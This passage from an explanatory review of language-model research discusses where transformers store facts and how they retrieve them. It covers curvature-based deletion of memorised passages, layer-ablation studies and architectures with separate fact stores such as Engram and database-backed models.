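| Plain statements | 100% | 58% | 53% | 39% |
| Implied facts | 100% | 99% | 98% | 93% |

After training on the plain statements, the model gave "Copperton" almost the same probability following "The capital city of Andoria is not" as without the "not". It had learned which words go together but little about the relation. The implied facts depended on changes to the lowest third of the layers, while direct answers learned from plain statements depended on the middle layers. The order of the text may explain the success with reversed questions. In Zhang, Li and Wu's example passage, the city comes before the country, so the model is also trained to predict the country from text that mentions the city.

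Wording matters much less for facts that appear many times in a large model's training data. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant difference.

### Facts that fine-tuning leaves in the wrong layers

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied facts that people might want to add to a model. They fine-tuned six models on 1,000 biomedical facts, fewer than 5% of which the models already knew. One fact was that embryos express the protein IGFBP3, and another was that the drug mecasermin targets it. To test the models, they asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos. They repeated the study with facts about academic papers.

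The models memorised 97% to 100% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions. The researchers then copied the vectors for the first entity, here "embryo", from one layer into another during the same question. The table shows the biomedical results for three models:

| Model | Facts memorised | Two-step questions | With written reasoning | With vectors moved between layers |
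|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 50.4% |

Moving a vector adds no new facts, so the model must already have held what it needed. The most useful vectors were those moved from early and late layers into the middle ones. Dai, Rao and colleagues propose that fine-tuning puts new facts where the model can recite them, but that multi-step questions rely on computation in the middle layers. During training, the facts gradually became usable in more layers, but this often stopped too soon, because once a model recites a fact correctly, its training error is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

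The last column overstates how much a real method could recover, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 pairs. As a control, they inserted vectors from unrelated questions, which raised accuracy only to 18.4%. But the control always kept a vector in its original layer, so it tested only 36 pairs per question instead of 1,296.

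A training method based on the same idea gives firmer evidence. It adds a penalty that pulls the entity's vector at the layer halfway through the network towards its vector at the layer three quarters of the way through. The two layers are fixed in advance, and nobody intervenes when the model answers. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% in Llama 3.2 3B, with little change in memorisation. This suggests that the layer where a fact is available matters, but both models still answered more than 80% of the questions incorrectly.

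### Missing entries and unreachable ones

Calderon and colleagues tried to count how many errors occur because a model hasn't stored a fact and how many because it can't retrieve one it has stored. They treated a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it in its original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. They treated it as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two direct and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. The smaller Gemma 3 models were missing many more facts, from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

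Models also missed rare facts mostly because they failed to retrieve them, not because they had not stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. In models built for reasoning, using it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored.

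These counts probably overstate how often retrieval is at fault, because a model that can't answer the reversed questions fails the test even if it has stored the fact in the forward direction. Experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the reverse is a separate entry. If so, a model that has seen a fact in only one order lacks the reversed entry in its weights, which is a failure of storage. The model can still work around the gap by reasoning, testing candidate answers in the forward direction.

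Failed chaining is harder to classify as a failure of storage or of retrieval. In the network that Wang and colleagues trained, the second step failed because the upper layers had no copy of the fact. But the lower layers did, and a procedure that could return to them would have found it. For facts added by fine-tuning, moving a vector is often enough to produce the answer, so at least part of that failure lies in retrieval. The same is true when a model can recite a fact in its original wording but cannot give it in answer to a question.

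## Removing memorised content from trained weights

Language models memorise whole passages as well as single facts. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost the entire first Harry Potter book when given the first words of the opening chapter, according to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. If a model keeps such passages in different weights from its general skills, engineers could delete the passages and keep the skills. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), using a method that needs no list of the passages to delete.

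### Sharp for one example, flat on average

The method relies on loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error changes when its weights move in a given direction. For a small step of size t away from the trained weights,

loss ≈ starting loss + ½ c t²

where c is the curvature in that direction. The formula leaves out a term proportional to t, which is close to zero at the end of training.

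A model's word-for-word memory of a passage depends on the precise values of certain weights, so a small change to them can erase it. Researchers have used this sensitivity to detect memorisation. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured the curvature of the loss around each training image and compared it with existing memorisation scores. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar link in image generators. Generators trained on photographs of faces had higher curvature and memorisation scores of 23% and 40%, while those trained on a more varied collection had memorisation scores close to zero. Both studies varied the input instead of the weights, but a memorised example is sensitive to either change.

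Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many examples, which gives directions in the weights used for memorised content a lower curvature than directions used across many texts. Suppose, with invented figures, that one direction matters only for a memorised quotation. Its curvature is 100 on that quotation and 0 on the other 999 texts in a sample. A second direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 2 on all 1,000 texts. On the quotation alone, the first direction has 50 times the curvature of the second. Averaged over the sample, the first direction's curvature is only 0.1, so the second has 20 times the curvature of the first. Low average curvature therefore indicates directions that few texts depend on.

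### Deleting the flat directions

The edit treats one weight matrix W at a time, in four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. Record each vector a that enters W and each gradient g at its output, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each output number. Average the products aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and the products ggᵀ to get a matrix G.
2. Approximate the curvature for all the weights in W by the Kronecker product G ⊗ A, which contains every entry of G multiplied by every entry of A. This approximation is called K-FAC.
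3. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) uᵢ of G and vⱼ of A, with their strengths λᵢ and μⱼ. Each pair forms a simple matrix uᵢvⱼᵀ with a curvature of λᵢμⱼ. Rewrite W as the sum of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ over all pairs, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Sort the pairs by curvature and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

For example, if G has strengths 3 and 1 and A has strengths 4 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. To keep 60% of the total, the edit keeps only the pair with curvature 12 and deletes the other three, however large their share of W.

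K-FAC makes the calculation feasible. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, whereas A and G have two million in total. *AI Engram* (2026) explains that K-FAC relies on the simplifying assumptions that layers are independent of each other and that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its output.

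Memorised text is likely to break that second assumption, because a rare input then occurs together with a rare gradient. If both occur on the same one token in 1,000, with a strength of 1 each, the true average curvature is 0.001, but K-FAC multiplies two averages of 0.001 and gets 0.000001. K-FAC would therefore make such a direction look even flatter than it is. That could make memorised content easier to find, but it makes K-FAC a poor estimate of the curvature there.

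### What the edit removes

Merullo and colleagues mainly tested the edit on OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training data. They collected 1,000 passages from that data which the model had memorised, meaning that when given 64 tokens it produced the next 48 exactly. They used half of the passages to choose the edit's settings and the other half to test it. They also tested it on 512 historical quotations that they hadn't used to choose the settings, prompting the model to produce the last eight tokens of each. The best settings changed two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, and kept 60% of the curvature.

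They compared the curvature edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet needs a list of passages to forget, and learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that the error rises on those passages but stays low on other text. Low-rank truncation splits a matrix into simple pieces, as the edit does, but ranks them by size.

| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
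|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Low-rank truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those on its list but failed to suppress most of the quotations. The curvature edit suppressed both but raised perplexity by 20%. Low-rank truncation did about as well, so the results for this model give little reason to prefer the curvature edit. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter version, which still recited 28% of the quotations after that edit and 40% after truncation.

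The edit does not erase everything. The 7B model could still continue the opening of the US Constitution, but after "Double, double toil and trouble", from *Macbeth*, it only repeated the last words. Some of the suppressed text also returned when the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, and the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect that further training could bring some of them back.

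An image classifier gave clearer evidence of a separation. The researchers trained it with random labels, which it could only memorise, on 10% of the images. The edit reduced the share of these images given their random label from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Truncation removed as many random labels but recovered the true label for fewer images (58.9%).

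This result is more encouraging than that of Du and colleagues, who found that a small transformer used the same neurons for memorised wrong sums as for correct addition. The results may differ because the curvature edit deletes directions spread across many neurons and leaves the neurons in place.

### A gradient instead of a clean cut

Language models have many abilities between reciting a passage and reasoning about a new problem. After the edit, OLMo-2 7B kept 95% to 106% of its original score in logical reasoning, and 93% to 99% on open-book questions, where the prompt supplies the answer. It kept 74% to 86% on closed-book questions, which it had to answer from its weights, and 66% to 74% in mathematics. Some individual scores were:

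| Test | No edit | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, closed-book | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

TriviaQA is the most useful comparison because the model answers its questions both from memory and with the relevant Wikipedia page. After the curvature edit, the model kept 95% of its score with the page and 83% without it, so the edit harmed recall more than reading. The edit had a broader effect on memorised text than BalancedSubnet, but BalancedSubnet preserved far more facts and arithmetic.

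These scores show no sharp boundary between facts and procedures. Even memorised and ordinary passages differ only in degree. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, and ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly. A direction's averaged curvature depends on how many texts rely on it and how much, both of which vary continuously. A fact that helps predict thousands of documents can therefore have the same curvature as a general skill, and a rule that few texts need can have the same curvature as a memorised passage.

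The results for different kinds of fact fit this explanation. Among 26 relations, the edit hardly affected common ones, such as a country's largest city, but it reduced accuracy on company chief executives by 78%. The frequency ranking is approximate because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Rarity may not be the only cause, since chief executives were also unusually hard to recover with linear maps in GPT-J.

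A wrong closed-book answer also does not prove that the edit deleted the fact. Experiments on recall suggest that early layers add many of an entity's attributes to the representation of its name, well before layer 23. The edit may instead have damaged the later steps that select an attribute or turn it into an answer. Trying to read the attributes from that representation after the edit would help show whether the fact is still there.

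The loss of arithmetic is the most puzzling. One word problem gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many, and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, with 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on counting objects also fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. Merullo and colleagues have not established the cause. The model may have memorised small sums, or it may calculate with precise directions that most text doesn't use. The second explanation would fit the narrow heuristics that researchers have found in other models.

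The method also has practical limits. Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to delete, although calculating the curvature doesn't require them. Their language-model results come from only one model family. Goodfire says the edits may be heavy-handed and suggests further training afterwards to restore useful skills such as arithmetic.

*CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to insert new information rather than remove it. It changes the weights only in directions of low curvature, to protect the model's existing abilities. Information stored there might be easy to lose, since the curvature edit deletes those directions.

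### Truncation can reveal a fact

Low-rank truncation had earlier produced the opposite result for rare facts. It writes a matrix as

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the sizes s₁, s₂ and so on in descending order, and deletes the smallest pieces. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, tried this on individual matrices in GPT-J and searched for the best place and amount to cut. Their best single cut raised accuracy on CounterFact from 13.1% to 24.0%. The largest gains came from MLP matrices in late layers, and from facts that were rare in the training data.

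Much of this improvement came on questions that GPT-J had answered with a common word such as "the" before truncation. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small pieces, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked to name a language.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives an example from Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. After truncation, "the" fell to 3% and "Spain" rose to 30%. The model had already stored the fact, and truncation weakened a competing word. Balogh saw a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, where switching off influential neurons made correct answers more probable.

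This may also explain why truncation improved recall of rare facts in GPT-J, while the curvature edit worsened it in OLMo. In CounterFact, the model continues a sentence, and "the" is often a natural continuation. TriviaQA uses direct questions, to which "the" is a much less likely reply, so removing it would help less there. The aims also differed, since Sharma and colleagues chose the cut that gave the best accuracy on each task, while Merullo and colleagues looked for one that suppressed recitation.

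Chen and colleagues removed memorised content from a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence contained a trigger token, followed half the time by a filler token that was always the same and half the time by a target token that changed between sequences. To predict the target, the network had to find it earlier in the sequence. The full network predicted the filler about half the time, as in its training data. The last MLP layer had stored the filler, while attention had learned to find the target. When the researchers removed that MLP layer, the network predicted the target with a probability of about 98%.

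Chen and colleagues conclude that truncating MLP weights weakens simple word associations in favour of reasoning. This agrees with the curvature result on the use of text in the prompt, which both edits leave largely intact. But they also count factual recall as reasoning, because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in" to predict "Spain", whereas "the" can follow from "in" alone. "Spain" is also a stored association, so the Madrid example shows one stored answer replacing another.

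Truncation has limited benefit for longer reasoning. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised the GSM8K score of Microsoft's Phi-3 model from 56.0% to 66.1% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With the usual eight examples, Phi-3's score fell from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama's from 56.0% to 53.8%.

### Layers for recall and layers for reasoning

Other researchers have tried to separate recall from reasoning by switching off whole layers or groups of components. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with language puzzles and questions that require an inference. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they identified components that were more active for one type and disabled them:

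| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly support recall and late layers mainly support reasoning. The evidence is weak because they used only 30 questions of each type, so a drop of 15% means at most four or five more mistakes. Their list of consistently specialised layers also doesn't fit the conclusion well, since it has 15 recall layers between layers 3 and 25, but the only reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18.

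Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one layer at a time from versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, lowered accuracy in mathematics by 60% to 80%. The same layers mattered in the original models and after further training. On TriviaQA, the largest drop was only 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out except the earliest ones, which the models need to write coherent text.

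The smaller drop for facts fits the finding that models can often recall a fact by a second path. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a maths solution has many steps and a TriviaQA answer is usually short. If damage to a layer leaves each of ten steps with a 90% chance of success, the model completes the whole solution about 35% of the time.

The scoring method affects the results too. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same general-knowledge test in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, only removing the earliest layers made much difference. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and late layers made a difference as well. They scored most of their knowledge tasks by probabilities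 and GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, by written answers, so their finding that knowledge is in early layers and reasoning in later ones may partly reflect the scoring.

Even in these data, reasoning does not depend only on late layers. Removing layer 6 of Qwen3-8B severely harmed performance on GSM8K, as did removing layer 23 or 35. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a different account, in which the middle layers combine information and the outer layers mainly preserve and pass on what was in the input.

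The results of the layer experiments match those of the curvature edit in two respects. Song and colleagues found that removing a layer harmed closed-book answers more than open-book ones, and Nepal and colleagues found that it harmed mathematics more than factual recall. The results differ on where reasoning takes place. The curvature edit deleted much of layers 23 to 25 in OLMo and harmed facts more than logic, the opposite of what we would expect if late layers mainly handled reasoning. Both findings could be right if a late layer contains weights for recall as well as for reasoning, because removing the layer deletes all of them, while the curvature edit deletes only those that matter to few texts.

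### One direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a separation in the activations instead of the weights. They asked GPT-4o to score exam questions from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and added other sets that they classed as one or the other, such as PopQA for memory and GSM8K for reasoning. At each layer, they calculated the direction

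r = average vector for reasoning questions − average vector for memory questions

using the residual stream at the last token of the question. A question's position along this direction matched GPT-4o's score closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, lay near the middle. Like the curvature results, this is a gradient with no natural dividing line.

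Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of r to the residual stream of four models as they answered questions. They shifted the activations towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the memory side for memory questions, using a strength tuned on separate questions. Scores rose by 0 to 15.5 percentage points. Shifting the activations away from the reasoning side lowered scores less on GSM8K than on a version with changed names and numbers, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the original problems.

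These experiments show that the direction affects performance, but they don't establish that it switches between two separate mechanisms. The gains in OLMo-2 7B, the model that Merullo and colleagues edited, were also small. Its GSM8K score rose from 11.5% to 12.3%, whereas the model scored 67.5% in the curvature study. The tests must have used very different prompts or scoring, and a model that performs so far below its ability may benefit from changes that have little to do with reasoning.

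Hong and colleagues place GSM8K with reasoning, while in the curvature study it is among the tasks closest to recitation. The position along r describes a question before the model starts to answer, when the model has to recognise that the problem needs several steps. The curvature edit also affects the calculations that follow. In the sheep problem, the edited model planned every step correctly and failed only at the final sum.

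## Models built with a separate store for facts

Engineers can give a model a separate store for facts before or during training, instead of deleting memorised content from a finished model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one such design, Engram, in January 2026 and has since built it into a large released model. Other groups have added trained memories, blocks of neurons for particular topics, or an ordinary database.

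### A table of phrases inside the network

Ordinary models use several early layers to assemble a name from its tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe this as rebuilding a fixed lookup table by computation every time the name occurs. Engram does the lookup directly. At each token position it takes four steps:

1. Simplify the tokens. A fixed list merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
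2. Turn the last two tokens, and the last three, into row numbers. Even the smaller vocabulary allows about 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, too many for each to have its own row. A hash function therefore assigns each sequence to a row, and unrelated phrases sometimes share one. Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, because two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others.
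3. Join the 16 retrieved rows into one vector e.
4. Calculate a gate α, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well e fits the context, and add the gated vector to the residual stream.

Leaving out some rescaling and a small step that mixes neighbouring positions, the last step is

h′ = h + α W_V e, with α = sigmoid(h · W_K e / √d)

Here h is the residual stream at that position, d is its dimension, and W_K and W_V are trained matrices. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

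The name "Michael Jordan" leads to the same rows in an article about the basketball player and in one about the statistician. If the rows mainly describe the basketball player, they will fit the second article poorly, and the gate can shrink their contribution. In a trained model, the gate was high at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way" and of the phrase "By the way", so the table holds stock phrases as well as names.

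In the formula answer = A(question; D), the rows belong to D. A includes the hash functions, which are not trained, and the gate, the two matrices and the rest of the network, which are. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) divides such designs in a similar way, into a table, a rule for finding rows and a readout. Each row belongs to a phrase and is not a fact in the sense of a triple. Only the layers trained with the row can use its numbers. The rows for "Princess of Wales" might carry many attributes of Diana, and later layers would have to select the right one.

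### Fewer experts, more rows

Cheng and colleagues added Engram to mixture-of-experts models, which, like DeepSeek-V3, use only a few of their many small MLP layers, called experts, for each token. Experts and rows of Engram's table that a token doesn't use add parameters but almost no computation. The researchers moved different shares of these unused parameters from experts to the table, keeping total parameters and computation the same.

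Models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters did best when about 20% to 25% of their spare parameters went to the table. In the larger model, this split lowered the prediction error from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Giving the table about 60% worked roughly as well as having no table.

They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts to choose from in each layer, and the other had 55 plus a table with 5.7 billion parameters.

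| Test | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected version) | 60.6 | 64.0 | 3.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

The paper's abstract reports an MMLU gain of 3.4 points, but that figure is for MMLU-Redux. Surprisingly, the two tests of plain factual recall improved least, so at equal size a table of phrases is not clearly a better place for facts than extra experts. Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters, with the rest of the model unchanged, raised PopQA to 21.2% and TriviaQA to 51.8%.

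A table is easier to enlarge than a set of experts. The tokens alone determine which rows a layer needs, so a program can fetch those rows from ordinary computer memory in advance. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

Two large models released in 2026 use this design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists Engram as a component of the model of the same name. The French news report *DeepSeek dévoile un nouveau modèle IA puissant et économe* (Clubic) says the Engram table has 196 billion of the model's 763 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion parameters in similar tables and 125 billion in its main network. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that larger tables kept lowering the prediction error while test scores levelled off.

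### Why reasoning improved

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to the layers that the table frees up. If the table supplies the meaning of a name at layer 2, the next few layers no longer have to assemble it and can start on the rest of the problem, so the model behaves as if it had more layers.

They offer two measurements in support. When they applied the final matrix to each layer's output, the early layers of the Engram model were already closer to the model's final prediction than those of the model without a table. They also compared the two models' vectors at the last token of names and found that layer 5 with Engram was most similar to about layer 12 without it.

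The best position for the table also fits this account. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single table worked best at layer 2. It worked less well at higher layers, and also at layer 1, where attention has not yet gathered enough context for the gate.

This is good evidence that names are ready earlier, but weaker evidence about how the later layers use the computation this saves. Adding a vector for the whole name at layer 2 would make early vectors resemble later ones even if the following layers did nothing useful. In a test that asks for several items hidden in a long text, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97.0%, even when the researchers stopped the Engram model's training early so that both models had the same prediction error before the test. This gives some limited support to the idea that attention heads can attend to distant words when they no longer have to join neighbouring ones.

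### Stores with other kinds of address

Engram finds a row by exact wording, so "Diana, Princess of Wales" and "Lady Di" lead to different rows. A memory layer searches by content instead. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced up to three MLP layers with a shared list of trained keys and values. The layer turns the residual stream into a query, finds the few keys that match it best and adds up their values, giving better matches more weight. Two wordings can therefore reach the same entry if earlier layers give them similar vectors.

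Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow. Berges and colleagues used a shortcut from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), which builds each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys form about a million keys. The layer compares each half of the query with one list, which takes 2,048 comparisons of half-length vectors.

Unlike Engram, memory layers helped most with facts. A model with 128 billion parameters of memory and 1.3 billion other parameters came close to Llama 7B on factual questions, although Llama was trained with ten times as much computation. Replacing more than three MLP layers with memory layers made the model worse, so memory layers could not do everything that MLP layers do.

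In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) organized the store by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had 65,536 groups. Each group has its own block of extra MLP neurons. For each question, a separate program finds the closest group at each level and attaches the matching blocks to the model.

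When a model with 160 million parameters fetched 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion, its average score on tests of specific knowledge rose from 34.1% to 40.3%. It scored 35.7% with a fixed block of the same size, so most of the gain came from fetching blocks on the right topic.

Only one of these designs stores facts that a person can read. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a language model to extract 54.6 million triples of subject, relation and value from Wikipedia and put them in a database. They call models that use this database large memory language models, also known as limited memory language models. To state Napoleon's date of birth, the model writes a query containing the subject, Napoleon, and the relation, date of birth. A program finds the entry with the most similar wording and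 inserts its value into the text, and the model continues writing.

During training, the researchers left the inserted values out of the error calculation. The model therefore learned when to query the database and how to use the results, but training did not directly reward it for memorising the values. With 382 million parameters, it scored 31.9% on FactScore, which measures the share of statements in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. A model of the same size trained without a database scored 14.0%, and Llama 2 7B scored 34.0%.

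### Changing the store while the network stays frozen

A readable database is easy to edit. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on a set of 200 invented authors by removing the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the edited model from one that had never seen those entries, and answers about the other authors did not get worse. The best competing method, which changed the weights, made the model worse at other questions.

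Editing a table of phrases is harder, because one fact can involve many rows and one row can serve many facts. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, worked on LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with a phrase table, and froze everything except the table. To change Alex's employer, for example, their method takes three steps:

1. Have the model write several versions of the question.
2. Search for one vector that produces the new answer in all of them when the method adds it to the table's output at the last token of "Alex".
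3. List the rows that each version looks up there, such as those for "of Alex" and "employer of Alex". Calculate changes to these rows that add up to roughly the required vector, with a higher penalty for changing short or common phrases.

If a question uses two rows, and the penalty for one is ten times the penalty for the other, the row with the lower penalty takes ten times as much of the change. Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, one batch after another:

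| Method | Edited prompts | Unseen rewordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| MoEEdit, which changes the experts | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary training of the subject's rows | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

For about 2% of the rewordings, the model looked up none of the changed rows, and these accounted for half of the failures on rewordings. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. It could also use the edited facts to answer questions with several steps, but mainly when it wrote the steps out. When it did, it was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method; otherwise, it did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Writing down an intermediate name gives the model a chance to look up that name's rows.

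Among results for language models of practical size, this is the closest to the swap test on a small transformer, because the frozen network returned thousands of new facts from a changed table. But the second step resembles ROME's search for any vector that gives the desired answer, so the old fact could still be stored in the experts.

Pouransari and colleagues have evidence that a whole store can be added to a model after it has been trained. They froze the weights of finished models and trained new memory banks for them. Gemma 3 270M gave the correct atomic number of an element 1.7% of the time without a bank and 49.2% of the time with one. The bank had to be trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, whereas adding a fact to the database of Zhao and colleagues takes one new entry.

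### What the main network still knows

If a store held all of a model's facts, switching it off should remove them. Cheng and colleagues switched off the store in Engram. The model kept 29% to 44% of its score on tests of factual knowledge and 81% to 93% on reading tests, where the text contains the answer. The table compares these results with those of the database model. Its Engram scores without the store are calculated from the percentages kept.

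| System | Test | Store on | Store off | Similar model trained without a store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram, 26.7 billion parameters | TriviaQA | 50.7 | about 15 | 48.8 |
| Engram, 26.7 billion parameters | C3 (reading) | 63.6 | about 59 | 60.1 |
| Database model, 382 million parameters | FactScore | 31.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Database model, 382 million parameters | T-REx | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 |

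Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. The figures could also mean that later layers use the table to identify whom a name refers to. Removing it would then also block access to facts about that person stored in the experts. Scores on a reading test would fall less, because the model can often copy the answer from the text without knowing anything about the people in it. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the network never had to work without the table in training, so some of the loss may come from the disruption of removing it. The 15% is therefore a minimum for what the main network could recall if it had another way to identify names.

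The database model is clearer evidence that facts remain in the weights. With the database off, it still reached about three quarters of the ordinary model's score on T-REx. Some of those answers may be guesses, since the test accepts the right word anywhere in the first five. On FactScore it did almost as well as the ordinary model, but both scores were too low for the comparison to be informative.

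Leaving values out of the error calculation seems to keep the model from learning the values it covers. For the invented authors, the model's error on these values stayed high throughout training, whereas it fell quickly with ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge stays in the weights. This knowledge probably comes from facts that the extraction missed or that the text implies in other ways.

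Pouransari and colleagues tested Apple's design by blocking the one-sixteenth of the memory bank that best matched questions about atomic numbers. In a model with 410 million parameters, accuracy on those questions fell from 70% to 20%. The facts were therefore concentrated in a small part of the bank, although removing that part would also remove whatever else it held on related topics.

A more radical aim is a network that can reason but has few facts of its own. Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, tried to move an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in this direction. They trained it to avoid the right answer when asked which country a city is in, unless the prompt contained that answer. At the same time, they trained a classifier to identify the fact from the model's vectors at layer 20, and adjusted the model to make the classifier fail. The model's accuracy fell from 100%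 to 0% when the prompt didn't contain the fact, but it still answered every question correctly when the prompt did. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, which is chance level for the 15 facts in the experiment.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the information may survive in other layers or in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. They also noticed that the altered model set out its solutions to maths problems in numbered steps, and suggest that forgetting had freed capacity for reasoning. This is unlikely, because fifteen facts take up a negligible part of a model with half a billion parameters. Peng and colleagues mention that a training penalty meant to preserve the model's language could have changed its style. Testing whether forgetting frees capacity for reasoning would require suppressing millions of facts and measuring how many problems the model solves.
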